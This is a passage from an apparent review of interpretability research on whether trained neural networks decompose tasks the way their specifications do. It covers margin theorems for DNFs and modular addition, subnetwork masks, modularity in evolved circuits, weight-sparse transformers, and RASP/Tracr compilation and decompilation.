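with 1 for true and −1 for false, and let the logit be the sum of the hidden neurons minus 1. For a margin of 1, the neurons must add up to at least 2 on the seven inputs that satisfy the formula and stay at zero on the other nine. An aligned network does this with two neurons, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₃ + x₄), whose squared weights add up to 4. A memorising network has one neuron for each satisfying input. Its neuron for the input where only x₁ and x₂ are true is

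ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ − 2)

The squares of this neuron's weights and bias add up to 8, and the seven neurons together have a total of 56.

We can gradually change this neuron into an aligned one by replacing it with ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − s(x₃ + x₄) − 2s) and lowering s from 1 to 0. Throughout the change, the neuron still gives 2 on its own input and zero on all nine "no" inputs, while the sum of the squares of its input weights and bias falls steadily from 8 to 2. The memorising network is therefore not a KKT point.

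Alignment also gives the smallest norm. Suppose the neuron's weighted sum is v on the input where only x₁ and x₂ are true. Making x₂ false turns this into a "no" input, so the sum must drop from v to zero or below. The change lowers the sum by twice the weight on x₂, so that weight must be at least v/2. The same holds for x₁. Weights of v/2 on these two variables are enough, and any additional weight increases the norm.

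No neuron can work for both clauses. If it did, it would be active when only x₁ and x₂ are true and when only x₃ and x₄ are true. These inputs are opposites, so adding the neuron's two sums cancels the weighted variables and leaves only the bias terms, which means the bias must be positive. But the neuron must be inactive when only x₁ and x₃ are true and when only x₂ and x₄ are true. These inputs are opposites too, so the bias can't be positive.

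However, several neurons may share one clause. Splitting ReLU(x₁ + x₂) into two copies of ReLU(x₁/2 + x₂/2) leaves the total output unchanged and halves the sum of squared input weights from 2 to 1. In the networks of Adler and colleagues, clauses could also share neurons, because training also set the output weights, and negative output weights cancelled the false alarms.

The theorem doesn't rule out KKT points that neither memorise nor have the smallest norm, so the claim that training reaches aligned networks depends on the experiments.

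Some limit on the formulas or inputs is also unavoidable. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that, for k of 3 or more, no efficient algorithm can recover a DNF with k clauses from examples in general unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists believe is false. If training quickly aligned neurons with the clauses for every formula and every distribution of inputs, one could recover the formula efficiently by training a network and reading its weights. Classifying the inputs correctly without recovering the DNF is easier, because an algorithm can use a larger CNF instead. It finds this CNF by starting with every candidate clause and deleting those that the examples contradict.

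### Modular addition

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, studied addition modulo a prime p. Their network has one hidden layer without biases, and its neurons square their input instead of applying a ReLU. For inputs a and b, a neuron contributes

(u(a) + v(b))² · w(c)

to the logit of answer c, where u, v and w are lists of weights. The researchers proved that if the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons and trains on every pair, any network with the largest margin has two properties:

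- Each neuron's u, v and w are waves with a single shared frequency.
- Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one neuron.

Averaged over all pairs, a neuron's advantage for the right answer is proportional to

Σ û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j)

where û(j) is the strength of frequency j in u, and the sum leaves out frequency 0. The norm limits the sum of the squared strengths. Dividing this budget equally between two frequencies reduces each strength by a factor of √2 and each product to 35% of its former value, so the total falls to 71%. A neuron therefore does best with one frequency.

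The network as a whole does best with all the frequencies. With p = 7, adding frequency 3 to the earlier table of scores for 3 + 6 raises the right answer's score from 2 to 3 and brings every wrong answer's score to −0.5. If the total strength of the frequencies stays fixed at 1, the gap between the right answer's score and the highest wrong answer's score is 0.38 with frequency 1 alone, 0.80 with frequencies 1 and 2, and 1.17 with all three.

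Morwani and colleagues also describe a memorising network that gets every sum right using two neurons for each pair of inputs, or 10,082 neurons when p = 71. Its weights have no preferred frequency, and its margin is lower.

The proof uses an unusual norm, which adds up the cubes of the neurons' norms, whereas weight decay adds up their squares. This is a limitation, but the experiments suggest the result holds more widely. With p = 71 and 500 neurons, networks with squaring activations trained with this norm had almost exactly one frequency per neuron. In ordinary ReLU networks with standard weight decay, the strongest frequency typically held about 90% of a neuron's power. In both kinds of network, the neurons were spread almost evenly over all frequencies.

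*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to sums of k numbers, for neurons that raise their input to the power k. Again, every frequency appears, but the proof requires at least 2^(2k−2) · (p − 1) neurons, which is 2,944 for four numbers modulo 47. Morwani and colleagues have a similar theorem for some other groups, including the permutations of up to five objects. In that theorem, each neuron uses one representation, and every representation except the trivial one appears. The theorem does not settle the dispute over matrices and cosets.

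### How many frequencies are enough?

For p = 113, the largest margin requires all 56 frequencies, but the transformer that Nanda and colleagues took apart used five. A theorem by McCracken and colleagues helps to explain how so few can be enough. It assumes that the neurons are already waves, and that the network adds up m frequencies, drawn at random, with equal strength. Let n be the modulus, ρ the desired chance of success and δ the desired margin per frequency. If

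m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

then, with probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm. The required number grows only with the logarithm of n.

For n = 113 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives four frequencies at ρ = 0.5 and six at ρ = 0.9. Solving it for ρ shows that five frequencies succeed with probability at least 88%. The trained network's five frequencies fit the formula well, but the fit depends on δ. With δ = 0.3, the formula gives eight at ρ = 0.5.

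The theorem gives a sufficient number of frequencies, which can be more than a trained network uses. In the idealised Clock, the trained network's five frequencies separate the right answer from its closest rival by 2.41, or 0.48 per frequency. The theorem would require eleven random frequencies to guarantee a margin that large with a probability of only one half.

A network's design seems to determine whether it uses all the frequencies or only a few. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer and no embedding learn about n/2 frequencies, as the maximum-margin theorem predicts. Adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number to the order of log n.

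A scaling argument suggests that an embedding makes weight decay favour using fewer frequencies. In a ReLU network without an embedding, each frequency's output depends on the product of two layers of weights, so the sum of squared weights it needs grows in proportion to its output. Splitting the same total output among ten frequencies then leaves the sum unchanged. With an embedding, three layers multiply together, and the sum grows only as the output to the power ⅔. Ten equal shares then need a sum 2.15 times as large as a single frequency needs, and weight decay penalises the larger sum. Splitting the output also increases the sum for squaring neurons, but the cubes in the norm of Morwani and colleagues remove this effect.

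### Why one task matches its specification and the other does not

Neither theorem uses the specification. The small-norm pressure favours parts that a given kind of neuron can compute with small weights, and whether these match the written parts depends on the task. In a read-once DNF, a neuron that detects a clause needs weight on each of the clause's variables and gains nothing from weight on others, so the clauses are the parts that need the smallest norm, and the network's decomposition matches the written one.

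The two cases of modular addition give a neuron no such advantage, since nothing in the addition table marks where sums wrap round. The parts that need the least weight are waves, so the network learns a different decomposition from the written one. We can therefore better predict whether a network will follow a specification if we ask how much weight each written part would need and whether the examples contain any sign of it.

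### Relaxing the assumptions

The maximum-margin theorem describes the best network but does not show that training reaches it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows individual neurons trained with the ordinary cross-entropy loss from small random weights. Each neuron begins with a mixture of all frequencies, which grow independently of one another. A frequency grows fastest if it starts out strong and its input and output waves are nearly aligned, and one such frequency comes to dominate the neuron. The dominant frequency varies from neuron to neuron, so a wide network covers all frequencies without coordination between neurons. In an experiment with p = 23 and 512 neurons, all eleven frequencies appeared.

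Most of this analysis still uses squaring neurons and trains on every pair. But when the team replaced the ReLUs in a trained network with squares, absolute values or fourth powers, accuracy stayed at 100%. With cubes or no activation function, it fell to about 4%. Squaring therefore seems to keep the aspect of the ReLU that matters for this task.

He and colleagues assume that frequencies are the right way to describe the weights. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derive that description from the training data. If a is fixed, the answer is b shifted by a. When the weights are small, these shifts dominate the gradient, and waves are the patterns that every such shift only multiplies by a constant. The same approach correctly predicted the frequencies in networks trained on XOR.

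Wang and colleagues also dropped the requirement of a complete and correct data set. They trained on 80% of the pairs and gave a tenth of those random labels. The result depended on weight decay, which in their theory acts as a threshold that a neuron's strongest frequency must overcome:

| Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fits all training labels, fails on new pairs |
| 0.0001 | Solves new pairs and also memorises the random labels |
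| 0.0005 | Solves new pairs and ignores the random labels |
| 0.001 | Does not learn the task |

The theory relies on small weights, so it describes the start of training better than the end. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) covers all of training for two-layer networks that start from small weights, and treats it as a repeated cycle of two steps. Inactive neurons first align with the most useful missing feature, then the active neurons reduce the loss, so the network learns features one at a time.

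The norm that training favours also depends on the training algorithm. Gronich and Vardi prove that Adam, a very common replacement for plain gradient descent, favours a large margin relative to the largest weight rather than to the sum of squared weights. Theorems about the usual sum-of-squares norm therefore may not apply to networks trained with Adam. Muon, a newer algorithm, favours another norm. Gronich and Vardi's proofs require smooth homogeneous networks, which excludes ordinary ReLUs, and assume that the proportions between the weights settle down.

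Biases and residual streams generally make a network non-homogeneous, and *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends the margin and KKT results to such networks. These results establish that training approaches a KKT point, but not what that point looks like for a particular task. Determining that took separate proofs for read-once DNFs and modular addition.

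## Whether each condition gets its own part of the network, and what training makes that likelier

When a network is too large for such proofs, researchers run experiments to test whether each condition of a rule has its own part of the network. That part need not be a neuron or a layer, so they search for a *subnetwork*, a subset of the weights that performs some function when all the other weights are set to zero.

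### Learning a mask

Lepori and colleagues trained networks to find the odd one out among four images or sentences. Three items satisfied a rule of the form "A and B" and one broke it, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. Each image rule combined two of three conditions: one shape lies inside another, the shapes touch, and the image contains a certain number of shapes. One language rule required a singular subject and a singular verb, so "the farmers near the parent is old" breaks it. Another applied the same requirement to pronouns such as "herself" and the nouns they refer to.

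The researchers then froze the trained weights and learned a *mask* for each condition. The mask multiplies each weight by a number between 0 and 1, and training adjusts only these numbers. For the A mask, training rewards the masked network for judging A while ignoring B, and slightly penalizes each weight the mask keeps. A setting that rises during training pushes every multiplier towards exactly 0 or 1. The weights multiplied by 1 form the subnetwork for A.

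To test a subnetwork for "inside", Lepori and colleagues used examples in which the odd image broke only one condition. If the network has a separate part for each condition, two things should happen:

- The subnetwork alone should do better when the odd image breaks "inside" than when it breaks "contact".
- The full network without that subnetwork should do better when the odd image breaks "contact".

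The two-neuron network from the first section would pass both tests, while a network that had learned only the combination should show no gap in either.

### What the masks found

Lepori and colleagues used two image-recognition networks, ResNet50 and Wide ResNet50, and BERT-Small, a four-layer transformer for text. They trained each network three times per rule. They also tried a vision transformer, but it never learned the tasks.

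The first prediction held for every rule and condition, but it also held in a control experiment on networks with random weights. Mask training could find a subnetwork in these networks that judged one condition and not the other, because millions of random weights contain so many subsets that choosing among them is itself a kind of training. The evidence for separate parts in the trained network therefore has to come from the ablations.

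The table shows whether the gap after ablation was statistically significant at the 5% level, and whether it differed significantly from the gap in random networks.

| Network and rule | Part removed | Differs from zero | Differs from random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, inside and contact | inside | no | no |
| | contact | no | no |
| ResNet50, inside and number | inside | yes | yes |
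| | number | yes | yes |
| ResNet50, number and contact | contact | yes | yes |
| | number | no | no |
| BERT-Small, subject and verb | subject | yes | yes |
| | verb | no | yes |
| BERT-Small, pronoun and noun | pronoun | yes | yes |
| | noun | yes | yes |

The "inside and contact" rule, which illustrated the method, gave no significant result for either condition in ResNet50. One of the three networks had not learned the rule properly, reaching only 75.9% accuracy, which left little data. In Wide ResNet50, only two of the six ablations gave a significant gap, both for contact.

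For images, the two columns are nearly the same test, because a random ResNet50 can't do the task. Removing weights leaves it at chance on both conditions, so the gap is about zero. In random BERT-Small networks, the gap often had the wrong sign, which is why "verb" passes only the comparison with random networks.

Results were mixed for the rule about number and contact. Removing the contact subnetwork mainly hurt judgments of contact, but removing the number subnetwork did not specifically hurt judgments of number. Lepori and colleagues conclude that contact has a small, separate subnetwork and that number is more spread out. Their weight counts don't support calling the contact subnetwork small. In two of the three networks, the contact masks kept between 6 and 8.2 million of 19.4 million weights, while the number masks kept fewer than 700,000 of 27.9 million. A small share of the weights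 is therefore enough to judge number, but removing them does not specifically disable that judgment, possibly because other weights can do the same job.

In one ResNet50 trained on "inside" and "number", the part for "number" also seems to have no sharp boundary. Lepori and colleagues ran the mask search three times for each condition. They measured the overlap in each layer by dividing the number of weights that all three searches selected by the number that at least one selected. The overlap was 96% to 99% for "inside" but 13% to 52% for "number". Overlap between the two conditions was lower still, at 3% to 32%, so the two parts are largely distinct.

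The method is also biased towards finding separate parts. For each trained network and condition, the researchers tried 24 mask settings and kept the one with the largest ablation gap in the expected direction on a validation set. They reused those settings for the random networks without running a separate search.

The language rules are also ambiguous, because the singular data set contains no sentence with both a plural subject and a plural verb. "Both are singular" and "subject and verb agree" therefore accept the same sentences in that data set. A network could follow either rule, though both rules require knowing whether each of the two words is singular or plural.

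Pretraining BERT-Small on general text made the ablation gaps more consistent across training runs, but ResNet50 got no such benefit from pretraining on unlabelled images from the same tasks. Perhaps general text helps because it requires a network to use whether a noun is singular or plural in many different ways, and the images offered no comparable variety.

### Separate parts, but duplicate functions

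Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) introduced the mask method in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* to test whether networks use different weights for different functions and reuse the same weights for the same function. They found a good deal of specialization but little reuse.

To test whether different operations use different weights, they trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers modulo 100, with an extra input that named the operation, so the specification has two explicit cases. The masks for addition and multiplication shared many weights in the first and last layers and fewer in between, and multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. When a feedforward network, which has no feedback loops, kept only the weights for addition, it tended to add even when the input specified multiplication. Its weights were therefore divided roughly by case, as the specification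 is. The LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory, instead gave invalid answers when it kept only the weights for the wrong operation, so its two operations seem to be less separate.

Csordás and colleagues tested for reuse by training networks to compute both a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. A programmer would define addition once and call it twice. The feedforward network could have done the same, because it received only one pair of numbers at a time, but both it and the LSTM learned addition separately for each sum. When the researchers removed the feedforward network's weights for a + b, its accuracy fell to 20% on that sum and stayed at 94% on c + d. In the same test, the LSTM's accuracy was 2% on a + b and 100% on c + d.

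Csordás and colleagues suggest that a network learns a separate adder for each pair of numbers because it has no easy way to send data to a shared one. In an ordinary network, the weights that move a value also transform it. To reuse one adder, the network would have to bring both pairs to it in the same format and send each result to its own output, which is apparently harder than learning a second adder.

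Csordás and colleagues found a similar pattern in SCAN, a data set of commands such as "jump twice", which the network must translate into "JUMP JUMP". They first trained networks on all kinds of commands, then trained masks on a subset in which "jump" never appeared in combination with other words. The masked networks did poorly on the missing combinations, and the masks had removed almost half of the output weights for "JUMP". They conclude that the networks had learned separate weights for particular combinations instead of one general rule for "twice".

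This conclusion is less secure than the one about addition, because the mask removes every weight the subset doesn't need, and that could include the connection from "jump" to a general rule the network does have. Lepori and colleagues also point out that nobody in that study searched for a subnetwork that implements "repeat".

### The experimenter names the parts

In all these experiments, the experimenter has to specify in advance which functions to look for, a weakness that Lepori and colleagues acknowledge. A failed search therefore rules out only the decomposition being tested. For example, a mask search in a network that adds modulo 113 could look for a part that handles sums that wrap round. If the search failed, the result would not reveal the five frequencies that the network uses.

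A successful search can mislead in the opposite way, because mask training can assemble a function that the network never used. Ablation partly guards against this. But even a clean ablation shows only that the named division fits, and several others might fit equally well, as discussed in a later section.

Another way to approach the question is to change how a network develops and see whether its parts become more distinct.

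### Goals that change but share subgoals

Researchers who simulate evolution came across the problem of missing parts long before mechanistic interpretability. In 2005, Kashtan and Alon evolved logic circuits for goals such as

(X xor Y) and (Z xor W)

where "X xor Y" means that exactly one of the two is true. *Facilitated Variation* describes the same kind of experiment in more detail. The circuits consist of NAND gates, which compute "not (A and B)". A program mutates a population of circuits and keeps those that give the right output for the largest share of input combinations.

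Circuits that evolve for one fixed goal stay low in *modularity*, which is how well the wiring splits into groups with many connections inside and few between them. In *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity*, the goal was "x equals y, and w equals z", which divides into two comparisons and a final "and". The circuits that evolved had no modular structure and used eleven gates, the smallest possible number. Mixing the conditions saves one gate over the twelve-gate textbook design, which has a separate five-gate block for each comparison and two gates for the "and".

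According to *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, evolution usually produces non-modular designs because they far outnumber modular ones and tend to perform better. Even a population that starts with a modular design soon loses it, because there is almost always some new connection between the modules that improves performance.

Kashtan and Alon evolved modular circuits by repeatedly changing the goal while keeping its subgoals. For example, one goal might join two comparisons with "and", and the next might join the same two with "or". A circuit with a block for each comparison can adapt by changing only its last step, whereas a circuit that mixes them may need rewiring throughout. Kashtan and Alon suggest that the changes guide the population of circuits to a region where good solutions for all the goals lie close together, and that these solutions are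 modular.

Changing goals must share subgoals to produce modularity. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012) reviews this work and reports that goals that changed at random did not produce it. Changing goals with shared subgoals also made evolution faster, particularly for hard problems. But modularity declined once the goals stopped changing, so a developer who wanted to keep it would have to keep varying the task.

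These results come from small circuits and simulated evolution, so they are only suggestive for networks trained by gradient descent. The measure is also weaker than an ablation because, as Csordás and colleagues argue, densely connected groups of units do not necessarily have distinct functions.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) directly compares evolution with gradient descent, using small networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. The picture therefore shows the network's output for every possible input, and one can draw each hidden neuron's activity in the same way.

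The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from a set of fifteen. The site mutated the networks that generated the chosen pictures and occasionally added neurons or connections. One lineage led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into ordinary layers. They then gave a copy of this architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull, and the two pictures look the same.

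The hidden neurons of the evolved and trained networks differ. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and some neurons correspond to the eyes, nose or mouth. The trained network has twelve layers of irregular patterns before the output, and its left and right sides match only at the end. Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time. Varying one weight in the evolved network opened and closed the mouth, and varying another made the skull wink, whereas every weight in the trained network produced meaningless distortions.

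Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because separate mechanisms handle what could be one regularity, much as the networks of Csordás and colleagues learned addition twice. It is entangled because features that should be independent affect one another. The opposite is a *unified factored representation*, which has one mechanism for each regularity and separate mechanisms for independent features.

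The trained network might look orderly if its hidden values were described differently. Braun and colleagues showed that hidden values can be mixed in countless ways without changing the output. To address this, Kumar and colleagues also changed the weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on how the hidden values are described. The evolved network's skull still varied in meaningful ways, while the trained network's did not. But their study covers only three pictures and relies mainly on readers to judge by eye what counts as orderly.

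It is also hard to say which part of the Picbreeder process matters. Kumar and colleagues stress the order of learning. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical before they looked like a face, and looked like a face before they looked like a skull, so each new feature could build on an existing one. The search method seems to matter less. In a 2011 experiment, Woolley and Stanley gave the evolutionary algorithm finished Picbreeder images as fixed targets, without people to guide it. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that the fixed target is a cause, which fits Kashtan and Alon's results.

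Picbreeder's users arrived at the skull without setting out to draw one, and their choices produced orderly networks only for the pictures they happened to reach. The process therefore offers no way to obtain such a network for a task chosen in advance, such as one with a written specification.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, looked for a method that works with a fixed target. They first repeated the comparison with a Picbreeder butterfly and again found irregular patterns after gradient descent. They then trained an autoencoder to compress and reconstruct the butterfly network's hidden activity, and penalised the butterfly network when that activity was hard to compress. Its hidden patterns became visibly more regular.

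They also applied the penalty to a transformer that learned division modulo 97. With weight decay alone, a typical run took about 79,000 steps to grok. Adding the penalty reduced the median number of steps over eight runs by a factor of about 12. These figures include only the transformer's steps, not the training of the autoencoder. Faster grokking isn't evidence that the network divides the task the way its specification does, because the regular patterns in modular arithmetic are waves, which aren't part of the usual specification.

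Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested orderliness by its effects instead of its appearance. One of their tasks was the function y = |x|, which a hand-built network can compute as

k · (ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)), with k = 1

They retrained networks on a different slope using only positive x, then trained them back to the original slope, and repeated this many times. In the ideal case, retraining changes only k in the hand-built network, so both sides of the function change and return together. Networks trained from scratch gradually forgot the function for negative x, which the retraining data left out. The hand-built networks forgot much less, unless the new slope was too far from the old one. Picbreeder networks had a similar advantage over trained copies.

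Lehman and Stanley point out that |x| is identical to a repeating triangle wave between −1 and 1. A network could be unified around either idea, and training examples from that range don't favour one over the other. They note that the best form may exist only in the experimenter's intentions. Encouraging order therefore doesn't by itself make a network follow its specification, because an orderly network can divide the task differently.

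### Charging for connections

A more direct way to encourage separate parts is to penalise connections. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved networks for problems made of several XOR subproblems. When selection rewarded only performance, the networks almost never had a module for each subproblem. When it also penalised connections, they had these modules in nearly every trial and performed better.

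A penalty for each connection discourages splitting one large weight into several small ones. Weight decay does not have the same effect, because such splitting can lower the weight-decay penalty.

The approach also works to some extent with gradient-trained networks. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) describes agents that learned to move around small simulated worlds while the researchers increased a penalty on connections. In two of the three environments, the networks consistently separated into one module for horizontal movement and one for vertical movement. In the third, one action sometimes became disconnected from the network. As the penalty increased further, the agents used only information about the goal, and beyond a certain threshold their performance collapsed.

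The largest experiment of this kind comes from OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code with most of the models' weights set to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and zeroed the rest. They gradually reduced the share of weights they kept, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models.

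Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed everything else in the model at its average value. The circuits in sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary, dense models that predict code equally well. Removing a circuit from its model severely harmed performance on the task.

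One task was to close a string with the right quotation mark. A programmer could write this as two cases, one for single and one for double quotes. The circuit has only nine connections, and neither case has its own branch. One neuron is active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, which determines the closing mark. The circuit does match a different specification of the task, which is to find the opening mark and use the same kind again.

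Another task was to close a list of numbers with one bracket or, if the list was nested, with two. The obvious specification counts the brackets still open, but the circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, much as head 0.0 does in the bracket classifier. A second attention head then checks whether the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues used this description to predict the model's mistakes. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment made the model close a flat list with two brackets. A very long nested list diluted the average, and the model closed it with only one. Dense models of similar ability were also vulnerable to long lists, so they may use a similar method.

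These examples show how readable a sparse circuit can be, but Gao and colleagues examined three circuits by hand and chose them because they looked simple. The measure is the size of a circuit for a whole task, and a small circuit is not necessarily divided by condition. The parts of the bracket circuit also have 283 connections to the rest of the model, most of which the explanation leaves out. Fixing the other parts at their averages is a weaker test than causal scrubbing, which Gao and colleagues say would ultimately be necessary.

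A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power for training and use as a dense model of comparable ability. Among models of the same size, those with more zero weights have smaller circuits but make worse predictions. Larger models ease this trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, still lists both the heavy computing requirements and the limit on size.

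Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to study dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, and trained translations between the two models' internal values at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark from double to single and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. The effect was smaller on another task.

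Later work supports the claim that sparse models are easier to read. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) describes experiments on dense models and models at several levels of sparsity that test how much conclusions about circuits depend on the extraction method. The next section covers a stricter constraint, which forces a transformer to be a readable program from the start.

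## Programs compiled into transformers and programs extracted from them

Sparse networks are easier to read than dense ones, but someone still has to work out their method. If researchers build a transformer from a program, they know the method in advance. RASP, a small programming language from 2021, makes this possible because its operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Researchers have also recovered programs from transformers that learned a task from examples.

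### The RASP language

A RASP program works with lists that have one value for each position in the input. It starts with two of them, "tokens" for the symbols and "indices" for their positions, and builds new lists with three operations:

- An *elementwise* operation applies a function at each position separately, as an MLP does.
- *Select* compares two lists and records, for every position, which positions meet a condition, such as "holds the same symbol".
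- *Aggregate* averages a list over the selected positions.

Select and aggregate together do the work of one attention head. In slightly simplified notation, this program finds the most frequent symbol in a string of a's, b's and c's:

```
everywhere = select(indices, indices, always)
share_a = aggregate(everywhere, tokens == "a")
share_b = aggregate(everywhere, tokens == "b")
share_c = aggregate(everywhere, tokens == "c")
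answer = the letter with the largest share
```

For the string `abac`, the shares are ½, ¼ and ¼, so the answer is a.

### From a program to weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. The compiler lists the program's operations and the values each variable can take. It turns each elementwise operation into an MLP, often a lookup table, and each select-aggregate pair into an attention head. It then assigns these parts to layers so that every operation comes after the ones it depends on. Each variable has its own dimensions in the residual stream.

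One example computes the share of x's among the symbols so far. The compiled model's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input. An MLP computes another, which records whether the current symbol is an x, and an attention head computes the last, which holds the running share. For `xacx`, the head's results are 1, ½, ⅓ and ½. If the RASP program is the specification, the network divides the task the same way because it was compiled from that program.

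A single attention head can't implement every condition. RASP lets a programmer select positions that meet conditions A and B, or positions that meet A or B. Suppose each condition adds 1 to a position's attention score. Positions that meet both then score 2, and all others score at most 1. Multiplying the scores by a large number gives almost all the attention to the highest-scoring positions, so the head implements "A and B". The same sum fails for "A or B", because positions that meet both conditions get nearly all the attention and those that meet only one get almost none. Lindner and colleagues prove that no other choice of attention weights solves this problem in general, if each variable has its own dimensions. Tracr therefore doesn't accept combined conditions, and a programmer has to merge the variables in an MLP first. A single ReLU neuron has a similar difficulty with an "or" clause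 when two of its conditions can be true at once.

### Compressing a compiled model

Compiled models use many more dimensions than they need. Lindner and colleagues compressed them with a single matrix, which maps the residual stream to fewer dimensions when a layer writes to it and back again when a layer reads from it. They froze all other weights and trained this matrix by gradient descent so that the compressed model would produce correct outputs and match the original model's values at every layer.

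The model that computes the share of x's worked almost as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A version with 8 dimensions had dropped the symbols that don't matter for the task. The two computed variables mostly had their own dimensions, while the positions shared dimensions in superposition.

The result for a sorting program was less tidy. The program finds each number's place in the sorted list by counting how many numbers in the list are no larger, and a second attention head then moves the number there. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its values at each layer differed from the original's, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean they point in the same direction). The original model has a separate dimension for each possible place in the list, while the compressed model seems to store the place as a single number.

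After this change, the model probably still follows the program's steps, since it appears to compute a place for each number and move the number there. But the compiler's labels no longer describe the model exactly, even though the training rewarded it for staying close to the original. Ordinary training has no such reward and can change every weight.

### What compiled models can and cannot show

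Compiled models can show whether an interpretability tool finds a structure that is really there. Researchers have used Tracr this way to test a method for finding circuits automatically. Lindner and colleagues call such tests a minimum bar, because compiled models are unusually easy to read. Each variable has its own dimensions, so a tool could pass by relying on this separation, which trained networks lack.

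Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained one transformer to take the weights of another as input and output its RASP program. They generated about 533,000 random programs of 5 to 12 lines and compiled them with Tracr. On 1,000 new programs, 73% of the output programs computed the same function as the original, but only 26% matched it line by line.

A decompiled program can differ from the original and still be right, because many programs compute the same function. About 60% of the random programs gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, although only about 5% had the same code as another program. In one answer that looked wrong, the decompiler had confused |x| with a function that returns x if it is positive and 0 otherwise, but the program applied it only to non-negative numbers, so the two versions behave identically.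 Thurnherr and Riesen point out that compiled weights are sparse and very different from trained ones, so their result doesn't carry over to ordinary networks.

InterpBench, a benchmark from 2024, tries to make the weights more realistic while keeping the mechanism known. It trains a transformer by gradient descent to match a given program's internal steps as well as its outputs. During training, the same interchange intervention is performed on a variable in the program and on the part of the network assigned to it, and the network is trained to give the same answer as the program. It is also trained so that interventions on unassigned parts leave its answer unchanged. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary network, but because the training uses the program, these networks provide no evidence about what training on examples alone would produce.

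Training may not find a short program even when one exists. In *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024) trained small transformers to copy strings of a's and b's, to swap the two letters, or to reverse the string. Each task has a RASP program of at most three lines that works at any length. The training strings were 31 to 40 symbols long, and the error rate rose to nearly 100% on strings not much longer than that. When copying or swapping, the networks mostly produced a correct beginning and then stopped too early. When reversing, they got even the beginning wrong, but those networks had only one layer, and the RASP program for reversal needs two.

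The comparison is slightly unfair to the networks, because the RASP programs fill in all output positions at once, whereas the trained networks generated one symbol at a time and also had to learn when to stop. In the training data, the correct stopping point was always between 31 and 40 symbols.

### Transformers constrained to be programs

Another approach is to restrict a transformer before training so that whatever it learns can be written as a program. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen replace the shared residual stream with separate named variables and make each attention head attend to exactly one position. Training determines which variables each module reads, and the researchers can then translate the trained weights directly into Python code.

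Such a program is an exact description of its network, so nobody has to test whether the interpretation is right. But it shows only that gradient descent can solve a task under these constraints. An ordinary transformer trained on the same examples may use a different method, and finding that method requires extracting a program from that transformer.

### Rewriting a trained transformer

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, do this for small transformers of the same design as GPT-2. Their dialect, D-RASP, replaces the yes-or-no choices of select with graded scores. For two variables q and k, a selector gives position s, as seen from position i, the score

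α(i, s) = q(i)ᵀ A k(s)

where A is a table of numbers. Aggregate weights each position up to i in proportion to e^α(i, s). If q and k both hold input symbols, A has one row and one column for each symbol, so a reader can look up how strongly one symbol attends to another.

The first step rewrites the whole network as a D-RASP program. The residual stream is a sum, so one can trace each contribution separately from the input through the attention heads, and each route becomes a variable. A transformer with one layer and one head becomes a 13-line program. Four lines are selectors, because the symbol and the position at one place can each attend to the symbol and the position at another. The rest are two aggregates, an elementwise operation for the MLP, five lines that convert variables into logits, and a final line that adds the logits.

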